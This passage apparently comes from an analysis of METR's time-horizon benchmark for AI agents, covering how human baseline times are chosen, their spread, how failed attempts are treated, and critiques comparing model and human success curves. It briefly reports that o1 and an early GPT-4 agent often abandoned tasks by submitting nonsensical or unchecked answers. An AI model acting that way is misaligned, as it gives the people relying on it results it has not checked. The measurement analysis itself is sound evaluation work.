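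Suppose a company with experienced developers is considering an agent with an eight-hour horizon. The best guess from METR's experiment is that the agent has an even chance of completing jobs that would take a freelancer eight hours in the company's repository. How long the company's own developers would need depends on how the gap between them and outsiders changes with the length of the job. At the ratios METR observed, the developers would need between 26 and 85 minutes. If outsiders instead lose a fixed 80 minutes, the developers would need six hours and 40 minutes. An employer who reads "eight hours" as a full day's work by its own staff would overestimate the agent by a factor of up to 18 in the first case and by a fifth in the second.

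The developers also have to check what the agent produces. If a review takes 3.5 minutes, the average for METR's maintainers, and the agent succeeds half the time, a maintainer who gives it a five-minute job will spend six minutes on average, because half the time they must also do the job themselves. Giving it a 40-minute job takes 23.5 minutes of the maintainer's time on average and so saves 16.5, though longer work would probably need a longer review. Work that is nearly right also takes time to fix. In the open-source test, METR estimated that even the pull requests that passed all the tests needed another 26 minutes of human work, about a third of the time the original task had taken.

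For reasons like these, METR warned in its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons against assuming that a company can delegate every task shorter than an agent's horizon. Converting a horizon into time saved would require measuring how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the agent, checking its output and writing code themselves.

### Which person to use

The main argument for timing outsiders is that an agent is an outsider too. It starts with the same instructions as the baseliner and no memory of the project, so both have to learn the codebase during the task. Outsiders are also more practical for measurements repeated over several years. METR can hire similar contractors for any task, whereas each repository has only a few maintainers, whose speed depends on how recently they worked on the relevant file.

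*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* disagrees, arguing that most software development requires a lot of context and that METR should therefore have concluded from its own experiment that its research measures the wrong thing. This is a strong argument if the purpose is to predict automation. A company considering giving a bug to an agent would otherwise give it to one of its own developers, so it could save only that developer's time, not the time an outsider would spend learning what DVC is.

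This criticism applies fully when someone uses the horizon to estimate how much of an experienced developer's day an agent can take over, but it is too strong as a criticism of the whole time-horizon series. METR wants to know how quickly agents improve, and a consistent human scale is useful for that even if few employers would hire the people it is based on. The maintainers' times would also have predicted what the 2024 agents could do in METR's repository less well than the baseliners' times.

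Albanie thinks the agent is an outsider only temporarily. Human employees absorb information that agents seldom receive: chat discussions, emails, plans, records of earlier work on the same machine, and the code of other projects that the program depends on. Companies keep much of this in formats made for people, and giving an agent access creates security risks. Albanie expects companies to overcome both obstacles because the information is valuable. Models read far faster than people, so they should then gain most of the benefit people get from onboarding. Time horizons should rise sharply above the earlier trend before settling into smoother growth.

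The results with models from 2024 and early 2025 support only part of this. In the open-source test, METR checked all 18 issues and judged that none required private knowledge. The agent could have found the projects' conventions in the surrounding code, yet most of its pull requests broke them. It needed to make better use of the information it had, and more documents alone would not have helped it much. Models have improved a lot since then, so the same test today could give very different results.

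If companies do give agents the information their employees have, the case for using outsiders' times becomes weaker. An agent that has read a project's entire history has more information than a contractor on the first day, so comparing the two would overstate the agent's ability. A maintainer would then be the more natural comparison, at least for work in that codebase.

An employer can run its own test by recording how long its developers take over a few dozen ordinary issues, having an agent attempt the same issues from the same starting point, and letting the usual reviewers decide what they would merge. This would repeat METR's internal experiment on a larger scale and give a horizon in the employer's own working hours. It would not show how much of the developers' speed comes from knowing the code and how much from ability. Albanie has called for a detailed study of onboarding time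 and time on task. Such a study could help to separate the two if it timed the same developers on comparable issues in their first week and again several months later.

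## Differences between skilled people

Outsiders all lack a maintainer's advantage, but they still take very different amounts of time to complete the same task. METR has only a few successful attempts per task, so a recorded task length depends partly on who made those attempts and on how METR combined their times.

### How far apart the times are

In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR measured the spread with a simple model. It assumes that each task has a true length and that each baseliner's time is that length multiplied by a random factor. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition:

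log(observed time) = log(true length) + error

The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same standard deviation for every task. METR estimated this standard deviation at 0.78, in natural logarithms, from the tasks that several baseliners had completed, using the geometric mean of their times on each task in place of the unknown true length.

One standard deviation of 0.78 in the logarithm of completion time is a factor of e^0.78, or about 2.2. Roughly two thirds of attempts fall within that factor of the true length, and four in five fall within a factor of 2.7, which METR rounds to 3. If a task's true length is one hour, 80% of successful attempts should therefore take between 22 minutes and 2 hours 43 minutes.

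Two people's times usually differ more from each other than one person's time differs from the typical time, because both contain an error. If two randomly chosen baseliners complete the same task, there is about an even chance that one takes more than twice as long as the other, and about a one in ten chance that one takes more than six times as long.

METR found that the model fitted reasonably well, with no clear sign that the size of the errors varied systematically. The spread in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis must have been similar, a factor of about 2.3, because a systematic error of that size moved horizons by the same factor.

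METR's estimate uses only successful attempts. Someone who would have needed ten hours for a two-hour task is likely to give up before finishing, so the spread among all qualified people is probably greater than 0.78.

### The claim that programmers differ by 28 to 1

Software researchers have argued about the differences between skilled programmers for more than half a century. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) tested whether people debug faster at a terminal or when they hand in a job and wait for the results. Twelve experienced programmers wrote and debugged two programs, and the differences between individuals were much larger than the difference between the two methods. On one program, the slowest programmer spent 170 hours debugging and the fastest spent 6, a ratio of 28 to 1 that became one of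 the best-known numbers in software engineering.

Lutz Prechelt criticised the 28:1 ratio between the slowest and fastest debugging times in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading* (1999). The ratio mixes people who debugged at a terminal with people who did not, so part of it reflects their working conditions. Prechelt also objected that comparing the slowest person with the fastest makes the result depend on two extreme cases. Prechelt proposed comparing the medians of the slower and faster halves, or of the slowest and fastest quarters, instead.

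METR's spread of 0.78 gives very different ratios depending on which of these comparisons one makes.

| Comparison | Typical ratio if the spread is 0.78 |
|---|---|
| Slower half to faster half (medians) | 2.9 |
| Slowest quarter to fastest quarter (medians) | 6 |
| Slowest to fastest of 4 people | 5 |
| Slowest to fastest of 12 people | 13 |
| Slowest to fastest of 40 people | 29 |

The ratio of slowest to fastest grows with the size of the group, even though nobody's speed changes. With 40 baseliners on one task, METR would also expect a ratio of about 28 to 1, so the 1968 result is less at odds with METR's data than it sounds.

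### What extra attempts add

Averaging the logarithms of n independent attempts reduces the standard deviation to 0.78/√n. The table shows the effect for a task with a true length of one hour.

| Successful attempts | Standard deviation | 80% of averages fall within a factor of | Range for a 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 2.7 | 22 to 163 min |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 30 to 122 min |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 34 to 107 min |
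| 4 | 0.39 | 1.6 | 36 to 99 min |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 44 to 82 min |
| 30 | 0.14 | 1.2 | 50 to 72 min |

A second and third attempt make the average completion time much more precise, but further precision is expensive. Thirty successful attempts at a four-hour task would take 120 hours and cost $12,000 at $100 an hour, not counting bonuses or failed attempts. Their average would still have a one-in-five chance of being off by more than 20%. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically has about four attempts per task. If half of them fail, only two completion times are left to average, and the result can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

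An experiment in the 2025 paper shows how this limits comparisons between tasks. Kwa and colleagues made a messier version of an HCAST task that involves finding one fact in a collection of documents. They replaced the file names with meaningless ones and the folder names with random numbers, and no longer told people which document to look for. The human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, and the researchers concluded that people did much worse on the messier version.

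The messy version probably did take longer, since searching unlabelled files should take more time. But 53 is 2.2 times 24, and a factor of 2.2 is one standard deviation for a single attempt. If each figure is an average of three attempts, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear by chance about one time in five, even if the two versions were equally long. Measuring the effect of the messiness would require many more people, and each could attempt only one version, because anyone who has found the fact already knows the answer.

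### Which average to use

Suppose four people complete a task in 27, 48, 76 and 134 minutes, which is about the spread METR's model predicts for a task with a true length of one hour. The table compares four ways of turning these times into one number. The last column shows the results if the slowest person gets stuck and takes 300 minutes instead.

| Summary | Slowest person takes 134 min | Slowest person takes 300 min |
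|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 60 min | 74 min |
| Arithmetic mean | 71 min | 113 min |
| Median | 62 min | 62 min |
| Fastest time | 27 min | 27 min |

The arithmetic mean is the right choice for a budget, because a company that gives many such tasks to randomly chosen contractors pays the slow ones for all their time, and its average bill depends on that mean. It gives the slowest person too much weight to be a good measure of how long the task takes a typical person. One unusually slow attempt raises the arithmetic mean by 58% in this example and the geometric mean by 22%.

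In its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR estimated that switching to arithmetic means would increase its averages by about 25%. The noise model predicts almost the same figure. If errors are lognormal with standard deviation σ, the arithmetic mean of n attempts exceeds the geometric mean by an average factor of

exp((σ²/2) × (1 − 1/n))

For σ = 0.78 and four attempts, this is 1.26, an expected increase of 26%. The agreement is some evidence that the model describes METR's data well. With two attempts the expected increase is only 16%, and with one attempt there is none because the two averages are the same. Switching averages would not change estimated times, so it would raise only some task lengths.

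The median is least affected when one person gets stuck, but it needs more data than METR usually has. With two attempts, it equals the arithmetic mean. With three, it uses only the middle time, and its errors are about 16% larger than those of the geometric mean if times are lognormal.

If the fastest time is used to estimate how long a task takes someone well suited to it, the estimate keeps falling as more people try the task. Under METR's model, the fastest of two people typically takes 64% of the true length, the fastest of four takes 45%, and the fastest of ten takes 30%. Tasks with many baselines would therefore look shorter than equally long tasks with few.

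### Skill, familiarity and luck

METR's figure of 0.78 combines at least three reasons why people's times differ. Some people are faster at almost every task. Someone may also be faster on a particular task because they recently did something similar. Luck also affects times, as when someone correctly guesses a bug's cause on the first try. Kwa and colleagues say that their baseliners' skills vary significantly and that they probably matched people to tasks imperfectly. General skill and familiarity must therefore both matter, but nobody has published an estimate of how much each contributes.

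One or two attempts per task aren't enough to tell whether a completion time reflects the task or the person. If the only baseliner takes three hours, the task may be long, or the person may be slow, unfamiliar with the tools or unlucky. If a second baseliner finishes in one hour, we learn that people's times differ on this task, but not why.

Luck is hard to measure directly because a person timed twice on the same task would remember the solution and finish much faster the second time. The closest alternative is to time one person on several near-identical tasks from the same family, although people also learn from one variant to the next. Consistent differences in speed between people are easier to detect, for example by having the same group attempt the same twenty tasks. But METR's 140 HCAST baseliners averaged only about four attempts each, some of which failed, so any estimate of one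 person's speed would be rough.

Luck averages out as METR collects more attempts at a task, whoever makes them. Differences in familiarity average out only if different people attempt the same task. A baseliner's general speed can cause errors across many tasks at once. If someone who generally takes 1.7 times as long as is typical provides the only successful time on ten tasks, all ten recorded lengths will tend to be 1.7 times too long. The ranges in the table above are based on independent errors, so they give the uncertainty for a single task but are little help in estimating errors that many tasks share.

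### Equal time, unequal results

When everyone gets the same amount of time, differences between people appear in their scores. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024) collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts on seven machine-learning research problems. On its scale, the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution by the designers scores 1. Experts scored 0 in 18% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. Some of this variation comes from differences in difficulty between the seven problems.

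The pass mark for agents on each RE-Bench problem is the average score from only about ten eight-hour expert attempts, so some experts fall short of it unless everyone scores the same. These few pass marks can also have a large effect on a horizon. On one problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 never reached the mark, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached it every time. In its March note, METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 without the tasks whose instructions are public, which include all five RE-Bench problems. The horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of RE-Bench.

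In METR's November 2026 pilot, everyone had eight hours to work on the same fine-tuning script, and the newer of the two AI models gave a 1.8-fold speed-up. Using a single problem removes differences between tasks, and random assignment prevents METR from giving the better model to the better engineers. But one group may still contain faster people by chance, and a factor of 1.8 is smaller than the typical spread between HCAST baseliners. If METR instead compared completion times, and these varied as much as they do on HCAST, it would need nearly 30 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.8-fold difference.

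### Which person a baseline should represent

METR's geometric mean estimates how long a task takes a typical successful member of its own pool. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the recorded times too short for the profession as a whole. But the baseliners also lack the context that people doing similar work in their own jobs have, which makes the recorded times too long for those people.

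A typical professional is the natural reference person for questions about ordinary jobs and costs. Kwa and colleagues compared the cost of running agents with a human wage of $143.61 an hour, based on the average pay of a mid-level Google engineer. More than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth as much as the human. If the reference person worked twice as fast for the same hourly pay, these runs would still cost less than a fifth as much. The choice of person therefore affects the cost comparison much less than it affects the horizons.

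Using the typical skilled person as the baseline also fits the definition behind METR's one-month forecast. Kwa and colleagues take it from Richard Ngo, who defines a one-month AGI as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable humans who have a month for the task. Such an AI has to outperform the median person but may still do worse than the best.

The staff of leading AI companies are a better reference for predicting how much AI could speed up AI research, because they do the work that agents would take over. METR's January note says that they would be faster than its baseliners but doesn't estimate by how much. The 0.78 figure can't supply that estimate. The fastest tenth of attempts at an eight-hour task should take less than three hours, but many of the people behind those attempts were lucky or happened to know the subject, and won't be as fast on the next task. If lasting differences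 in speed account for half of the variance, someone faster than 90% of people would typically need just under four hours. The best engineers at these companies may also be faster than anyone METR has hired.

The best person available would be a suitable baseline for judging whether AI has overtaken human ability altogether. However, METR would have to find the leading specialist for each task, and every recorded time would depend on how thoroughly it had searched.

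The typical professional's skills are also changing. The LessWrong post *cyborg evals* argues that most software engineers would now be significantly slower without language models than engineers were before such models existed. Its example is a METR task that took people eight hours in 2024 and now takes them 20. If the same slowdown occurred on every task, METR's measured times for new tasks would be 2.5 times as long as for equivalent old ones, a larger factor than the typical spread between people.

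The post's figures are illustrative and don't come from timed attempts. The closest evidence is METR's (2026) February update on its studies of AI-assisted developers, which reported that 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks lower pay, $50 an hour instead of the $150 in its first study, probably contributed. The survey doesn't show how much slower these developers would be without AI. METR could find out by having engineers who now use AI every day attempt some of its 2024 tasks without it.

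### METR's checks with the best and worst baselines

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the choice of person affects their results. They recalculated the results using only tasks with at least two baselines, taking first the best time on each task and then the worst. They also tried using only baseliners whose abilities they were very confident in. They describe their results as largely robust to these and other changes, but don't give separate figures for each. They ran the checks on a slightly earlier version of the analysis.

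The noise model suggests that with two successful attempts, the best time is typically 64% of the true length and the worst is 155%. With four, the figures are 45% and 223%. "Robust" can therefore mean here that the doubling time barely moved, but individual horizons must have changed a lot, probably by a factor of about two in each direction.

The checks are good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on whether METR happened to get a fast or a slow member of its pool. They are weaker evidence for long tasks, where attempts fail more often and fewer tasks have two successful times to compare. They also can't detect a bias that affects the pool unevenly. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the best and worst times on those tasks would both come from strong people.

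## Failed, abandoned and time-capped attempts

METR excludes failed attempts when it calculates task lengths. The 2025 paper leaves about 38% of HCAST attempts out of its averages, some of them because they broke METR's rules. The problem mostly affects HCAST, since few SWAA attempts failed and RE-Bench tasks have a fixed length.

### Why people fail

An online review of the paper by Kwa and colleagues lists three ways baseliners failed: they gave up, submitted a wrong answer, or ran out of time after eight hours. According to Kwa and colleagues, some baseliners lacked the expertise for the task, and others quit for reasons METR couldn't determine, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme also encouraged quick guesses. Unfortunately, the paper doesn't count the failures by cause, and three hours spent on a failed attempt can mean different things depending on why it failed.

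| How the attempt ended | What the time spent shows about the task | Could an agent fail this way? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer after serious work | A correct answer would have taken longer, perhaps only by minutes | Yes |
| Quick guess | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Quitting out of boredom or for better-paid work | Finishing would have taken longer | Not for these reasons |
| Quitting because the task looked hopeless | Finishing would probably have taken much longer | Yes |
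| Lack of expertise | This person needed longer, but a better-suited one might not | Less often |
| Interruption | Finishing would have taken longer | No |
| Technical fault | Little, if the fault used up the time | Yes, through no fault of its own |
| Eight-hour limit | Finishing would have taken more than eight hours | No, but agents have a usage limit |

Several causes can combine in one attempt. A machine-learning engineer who gets a security task may be stuck after 40 minutes, notice that another task is likely to pay better, and submit a guess. The log shows a wrong answer, but the engineer lacked expertise and also had a financial reason to move on. According to Kwa and colleagues, submitting too early is the only single mistake that is commonly penalized in HCAST tasks.

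Broken tasks probably explain few of the failures, because METR had someone complete every task at least once to confirm that it was possible. Many of these checks were done by METR's own staff or under looser conditions, so METR did not count them as baselines.

### How averaging successes shortens hard tasks

The time limit alone can lower the average. Suppose everyone would eventually finish, their times have the spread METR estimated (0.78 in natural logarithms), and everyone has to stop after eight hours. The average then excludes people who would need more than eight hours, and longer tasks have more of them.

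| True length | Share who finish within 8 hours | Length recorded from successes alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | over 99% | 59 minutes |
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |
| 32 hours | 4% | 5.9 hours |

Averaging successful times under a time limit gives nearly correct estimates for short tasks, but it makes a 32-hour task look only slightly longer than a 16-hour one, because the few people who finish either within the limit must be exceptionally fast or lucky. If nobody works longer than eight hours, the average cannot exceed eight hours. METR's counts are consistent with this. In both the original suite and TH1.1, the number of tasks with measured times of eight hours or more equals the number of RE-Bench tasks with baselines. If these are the same tasks, no HCAST task has a measured time of eight hours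 or more.

People who quit early add to the distortion if they would have been slow to finish. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and report that the human success rate on longer tasks is often below 50%. They are less confident in their length estimates for those tasks and expect that the estimates may be too low. If so, agents that pass those tasks get too little credit. Since the bias is greatest for the longest tasks, which only recent models can do, METR may also be underestimating how fast models improve.

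Leaving out failures also changes whose time the average represents. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post discussed below, interprets METR's task lengths as averages over its better baseliners, with different people succeeding on different tasks. This is a fair reading for the long tasks. If only two of five people finish a task, its recorded length is based only on those two people's times.

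### METR's reasons for leaving failures out

One of METR's two reasons is practical. A full description of how long a task takes would be a curve showing what share of people have succeeded after one hour, two hours and so on. Kwa and colleagues considered it too difficult to collect enough baselines to estimate this curve for every task. METR has about six attempts per HCAST task, counting failures. If half of them succeed, the standard error of the success rate is 20 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take 100 attempts, or up to 400 hours of work for a four-hour task.

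METR's other reason is that many human failures have causes that don't apply to AI models. A model doesn't get bored or leave for a better-paid task, and it usually has some knowledge of every field. If a security specialist gives up on a machine-learning task after an hour, METR doesn't want that hour to make the task look harder for a model with knowledge of both fields.

Judging by the success rates, most failures on mid-length tasks must have come from quitting, guessing, mistakes or a lack of expertise rather than from running out of time. Baseliners succeeded only about half the time on tasks with a recorded length of about an hour and a half. If running out of time had been the only problem, about 98% of them should have finished within eight hours, and 73% should have finished even if the true length were five hours.

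AI agents also quit and guess. Kwa and colleagues classified 32 failed runs by o1 and found that the model had abandoned the task prematurely in half of them, meaning that it submitted a nonsensical or unchecked answer. An early version of GPT-4 did so in 8 of 31 failed runs. METR counts such a run as a failure for the agent but drops a person's careless guess from the data. Dropping the guess is reasonable if the person guessed because of the pay and would otherwise have solved the task. If the person guessed because the task was confusing or offered no way to check the answer, the failure also shows something about how difficult the task is for models. Kwa and colleagues concede something similar about tasks that require guessing.

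### Treating a failure as a minimum

Survival analysis is a set of methods for using censored observations, where researchers know only that something took longer than they observed it. For example, when a medical trial ends before every patient has recovered, researchers know only that the remaining patients needed longer than the trial lasted. Applied to baselines, survival analysis treats a failure after eight hours as evidence that success would have taken more than eight hours.

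Let m be the typical time the task takes, f(t) the probability density of finishing at time t, and S(c) the probability of needing longer than c. Both f and S depend on m. For successes at times t₁, t₂, … and failures at times c₁, c₂, …, the likelihood is

L(m) = f(t₁) × f(t₂) × … × S(c₁) × S(c₂) × …

The estimate is the m that makes L(m) as large as possible. If completion times are lognormal with spread σ, then

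S(c) = 1 − Φ((ln c − ln m)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours, and a third fails after 8. METR's method ignores the third person and gives √(2 × 4), or 2.8 hours. With σ = 0.78, taken from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the survival method's maximum-likelihood estimate of the median, m, is about 4.7 hours.

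This result, 4.7 hours, is the geometric mean of 2, 4 and 12.7 hours. If the task typically takes 4.7 hours, someone who hasn't finished after 8 hours can be expected to need about 12.7 hours in total (averaging in logarithms). The method uses this expected time for the person who failed, and adjusts it until it is consistent with the average.

If a fourth person also fails after 8 hours, the estimate rises to 6.2 hours, while METR's method still gives 2.8. A 50% success rate is realistic for METR's longer tasks, so replacing METR's method with this one could more than double the estimated lengths of some of them.

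The survival method estimates a single number per task and takes the spread from all tasks together. It doesn't need a full success curve for each task, so METR's practical objection doesn't rule it out. The exact spread matters fairly little. Even a spread of 1 would raise the result for three people only from 4.7 to 5.0 hours. The method does need at least one success, because failures alone are consistent with any length above a certain point.

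In its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR agreed that survival analysis would increase its measured task lengths. Its only defense of excluding failed attempts was that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which accounts for failed attempts, gives time horizons 28–47% longer than METR's.

### Dividing by the success rate

A simpler correction is to divide the average time of successful attempts by the success rate. In the example with three people, 2.8 hours divided by two thirds is 4.2 hours.

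The reasoning comes from the cost of getting the work done. Suppose a company hires one contractor after another until someone succeeds, and each has probability p of success. On average, (1 − p)/p contractors fail before one succeeds. If successful attempts last T hours on average and failed ones last F hours, the company pays for

T + F × (1 − p)/p

hours in total. When failures take as long as successes, this simplifies to T/p. When they don't, T/p gives the wrong cost, because it treats a contractor who quits after ten minutes like one who works all day.

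The table shows how much the methods' results depend on when the third person gives up, with the other two still finishing in 2 and 4 hours.

| Method | Failure after 1 hour | Failure after 4 hours | Failure after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of successes | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| The same, divided by the success rate | 4.2 hours | 4.2 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Total hours paid per success | 3.5 hours | 5.0 hours | 7.0 hours |
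| Survival method | 3.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 4.7 hours |

The total paid per success is the right figure for a budget, but it combines the length of the task with the risk of hiring someone who can't do it. The survival method is better for estimating task length because it gives little weight to someone who leaves after an hour. Most people would still be working on a task of this length at that point, so the departure is only weak evidence that the task is long. Dividing by the success rate is useful mainly when an evaluator knows how many people failed but not how long they worked.

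### People who quit because the task looks hopeless

The survival method assumes independent censoring, meaning that someone who stops after three hours would have needed as much more time as a typical person still working at that point. A fixed time limit satisfies this assumption because METR sets the limit before anyone starts. An interruption such as a phone call or a sick child nearly satisfies it.

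Someone who quits because the task looks hopeless violates the assumption. That person probably had more work left than those who kept going, so the method fills in too short a completion time. If the third person in the example would have needed 40 hours, the geometric mean of all three would be 6.8 hours, not 4.7.

A wrong answer can cause an error in the opposite direction. Suppose that after eight hours the third person submitted a file with one column in the wrong format, and needed only ten more minutes to correct it. The three times would then average 4.0 hours. If the person lacked expertise, they may indeed have needed 40 hours, but most of that time would have gone into learning the subject, and METR wants to know how long the task takes someone who already knows it.

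It's impossible to tell from the times alone which of these happened. "Failed after eight hours" is recorded the same way whether the person was ten minutes or four days from a solution. More attempts of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still depend on the same assumption.

Some conclusions hold without the assumption. If the third person would have needed more than eight hours, the geometric mean of the three times must be at least 4.0 hours, so the 2.8 hours from METR's method is too short for this group. The median is 4 hours, because 4 is the middle of 2, 4 and "more than 8". If the third person had instead quit after one hour, the median could be anywhere from 2 to 4 hours. Late failures are therefore far more informative than early ones, and METR could use them without knowing exactly why they happened.

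METR could also learn why attempts fail by having reviewers use the screen recordings to sort failures into those caused by the task, by a poor match between person and task, and by outside events. It could ask people who quit how much more time they think they need, or offer a randomly chosen half of them extra money to continue. The survival method would be overestimating task lengths if those who accepted usually finished soon afterwards, and underestimating them if they remained stuck.

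### The human time horizon

METR did include failed attempts in one result, the human time horizon, which is the task length at which people succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimated it by fitting the curve they use for AI agents to the baseliners' successes and failures. The estimate was about 1.5 hours, much less than the roughly eight hours one might expect, given that baseliners could be paid for up to eight hours per task. It is also shorter than o3's horizon of about 110 minutes in the same paper.

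Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because many of the failures seemed to come from the pay scheme. They warn against comparing it directly with models' horizons. A baseliner who leaves a three-hour task after 20 minutes for a better-paid one lowers the human curve, but may be able to do the task.

METR's method of measuring task length lowers the figure further. In the calculation with an eight-hour limit, half of the people finish a task whose true length is eight hours. METR would record that task as 4.3 hours long, because it averages only the times of the faster half. Even baseliners who never gave up would therefore have a time horizon of about 4.3 hours on METR's scale. On these assumptions, the recorded lengths account for the fall from 8 hours to 4.3, and failures unrelated to the time limit account for the further fall to 1.5.

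### Comparing models with the human curve

The 2026 LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* questions the common use of the 50% horizon to judge how close models are to human level. People also become less reliable as tasks get longer, and METR's fitted curve implies that its baseliners would succeed on only 22% of 16-hour tasks. The post therefore argues that a model shouldn't need a 50% success rate to count as human-level at that length.

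It proposes using the task length at which a model's curve crosses the human one. Below that length the model is more reliable than the baseliners, and above it they are more reliable than the model. For GPT-5, the crossing is at about 4.5 hours, although its 50% horizon is only 2.3 hours. The fitted curves give these success rates:

| Task length | METR's baseliners | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
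| 98 minutes | 50% | 57% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |

Progress is much faster by this measure. The crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends continued, models would reach one-month tasks in December 2026 by the human comparison and in November 2030 by METR's measure.

The post also argues that the crossing point should eventually grow faster than any exponential. If an agent has horizon h and slope β, and people have horizon h₀ and slope β₀, the curves cross at the task length t for which

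log t = (β log h − β₀ log h₀) / (β − β₀)

The human curve is flatter, so β₀ is smaller than β. As models' curves flatten too, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point moves towards infinity. A model with the same slope as people and a longer horizon would be more reliable than they are at every task length. The post fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, and used it to predict that models would overtake METR's baseliners at all task lengths in September 2026.

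The slope of Claude Opus 4.5's success rate against task length was 0.40, compared with 0.38 for people, and the two curves crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The previous highest crossing point was 440 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* warns against taking the 444-billion-minute figure literally, because near-equal slopes make the result extremely sensitive to small errors, but concludes that Opus 4.5 was better than METR's existing baselines at all practical task lengths.

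The measure is more sensitive to the human data than this warning suggests. The post recalculated the crossing point assuming that better-motivated people would complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, rather than 22%. The result for Opus 4.5 fell from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes, slightly less than the 39 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Because a plausible correction to the human data can change the result by a factor of about twelve billion and reverse the order of two models, the measure can't yet support a doubling time of 1.9 months.

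According to the post, better human results would only slightly delay the date when models overtake humans, to December 2026 if people complete 50% of 16-hour tasks and to April 2027 if they complete 80%. But these dates depend on the choice of curve. Extending the trend in models' slopes directly gives a date around 2029, with a wide margin of error. The statistical evidence for the faster-than-exponential curve excludes GPT-2 and GPT-3 and, by the post's own account, is quite sensitive to which models are included.

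A commenter on the post also suggested that Opus 4.5 may have had a flat curve because it did surprisingly badly on some short tasks, not because it did exceptionally well on long ones. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and because this measure depends on the difference between two slopes, a flatter curve can push the crossing point far out. METR found a milder form of the same problem in the ordinary horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. When it replaced that model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better.

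The same commenter asked what it would mean for a hired person to have a 50% chance of succeeding at a year-long task, and whether someone who failed would still fail if given ten years. The post answers that METR's longer tasks may also be harder, more like proving a difficult theorem than writing a large but routine program. That is possible, but too few people attempted tasks longer than a day for METR's data to confirm it. The post extrapolates the human curve to a success rate of about 3% on a one-month task, which seems to assume a calendar month of 720 hours. With METR's working month of 167 hours, the same curve gives about 7%.

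### Why the human curve is so flat

The crossing point depends heavily on the slope of the human curve, and there is a tempting explanation for why it is flatter than those of most models: people notice and correct their mistakes, so their risk of failure falls as they get further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) discusses analyses that seem to support this. They describe the chance of success on a task of length t by a Weibull curve:

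S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale, and S now means the probability of getting through the whole task without failing. If κ is 1, the risk of failure is the same in every minute of the task, while a κ below 1 gives a curve that looks as though the risk declines as the task goes on. Hamilton (2026) obtained a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models.

But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't distinguish a risk that falls during a task from differences between tasks. Differences between people can also make the risk seem to fall. Suppose half of the attempts are by poorly matched people with a 50% risk of failing in each hour of work, and half are by well-matched people with a 5% risk. In the first hour, 27.5% of the attempts fail. By the start of the fifth hour, 93% of the remaining attempts are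 by well-matched people, and only 8% of all remaining attempts fail in that hour. The failure rate has dropped by more than two thirds, although no individual's risk has changed.

METR's baseliners were a mixture of this kind, since some had tasks only loosely related to their expertise. Matching people to tasks more closely could therefore change the slope of the human curve as well as its height, and a small change in slope is enough to move the crossing point by years or centuries.

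The eight-hour limit also lowers measured human success on long tasks. Given METR's spread in completion times, only 19% of people could finish a 16-hour task in eight hours, even if none of them gave up or made a mistake. The fitted curve gives a success rate of 22% at that length. The time limit alone would produce a rate about this low, so the result is weak evidence that people can't do 16-hour tasks reliably.

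The post is right that a 50% success rate at every task length does not measure human ability, and that comparing models with people requires knowing how often people fail. To make that comparison, METR would need new attempts by suitable specialists, with pay that rewards persistence and a much longer time limit. About 88% of people should be able to finish a 16-hour task in 40 hours if nothing else goes wrong. Thirty attempts would measure their success rate to within about 18 percentage points, enough to distinguish 22% from 50% or 80%. At $100 an hour, the attempts would cost at most $120,000 before bonuses.

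## Estimated times for tasks without a timed success

METR uses an estimate for a task that nobody finished, because even the survival method cannot give a length for it. According to METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, it also uses an estimate when it asked nobody to baseline a task or when nobody it asked chose to. Fithian adds that METR also uses an expert's figure when it has timings but considers them invalid, for example because too few people succeeded.

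The reason a task has no timed success affects how much to trust its estimate. A task that METR never offered to anyone may be ordinary. One that contractors turned down may have looked long or outside their field, since the pay scheme rewarded them for choosing tasks they could finish quickly. If several people tried a task and failed, it is probably long, difficult or unclear, and the estimate covers work that nobody completed under timed conditions.

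### How a researcher arrives at a number

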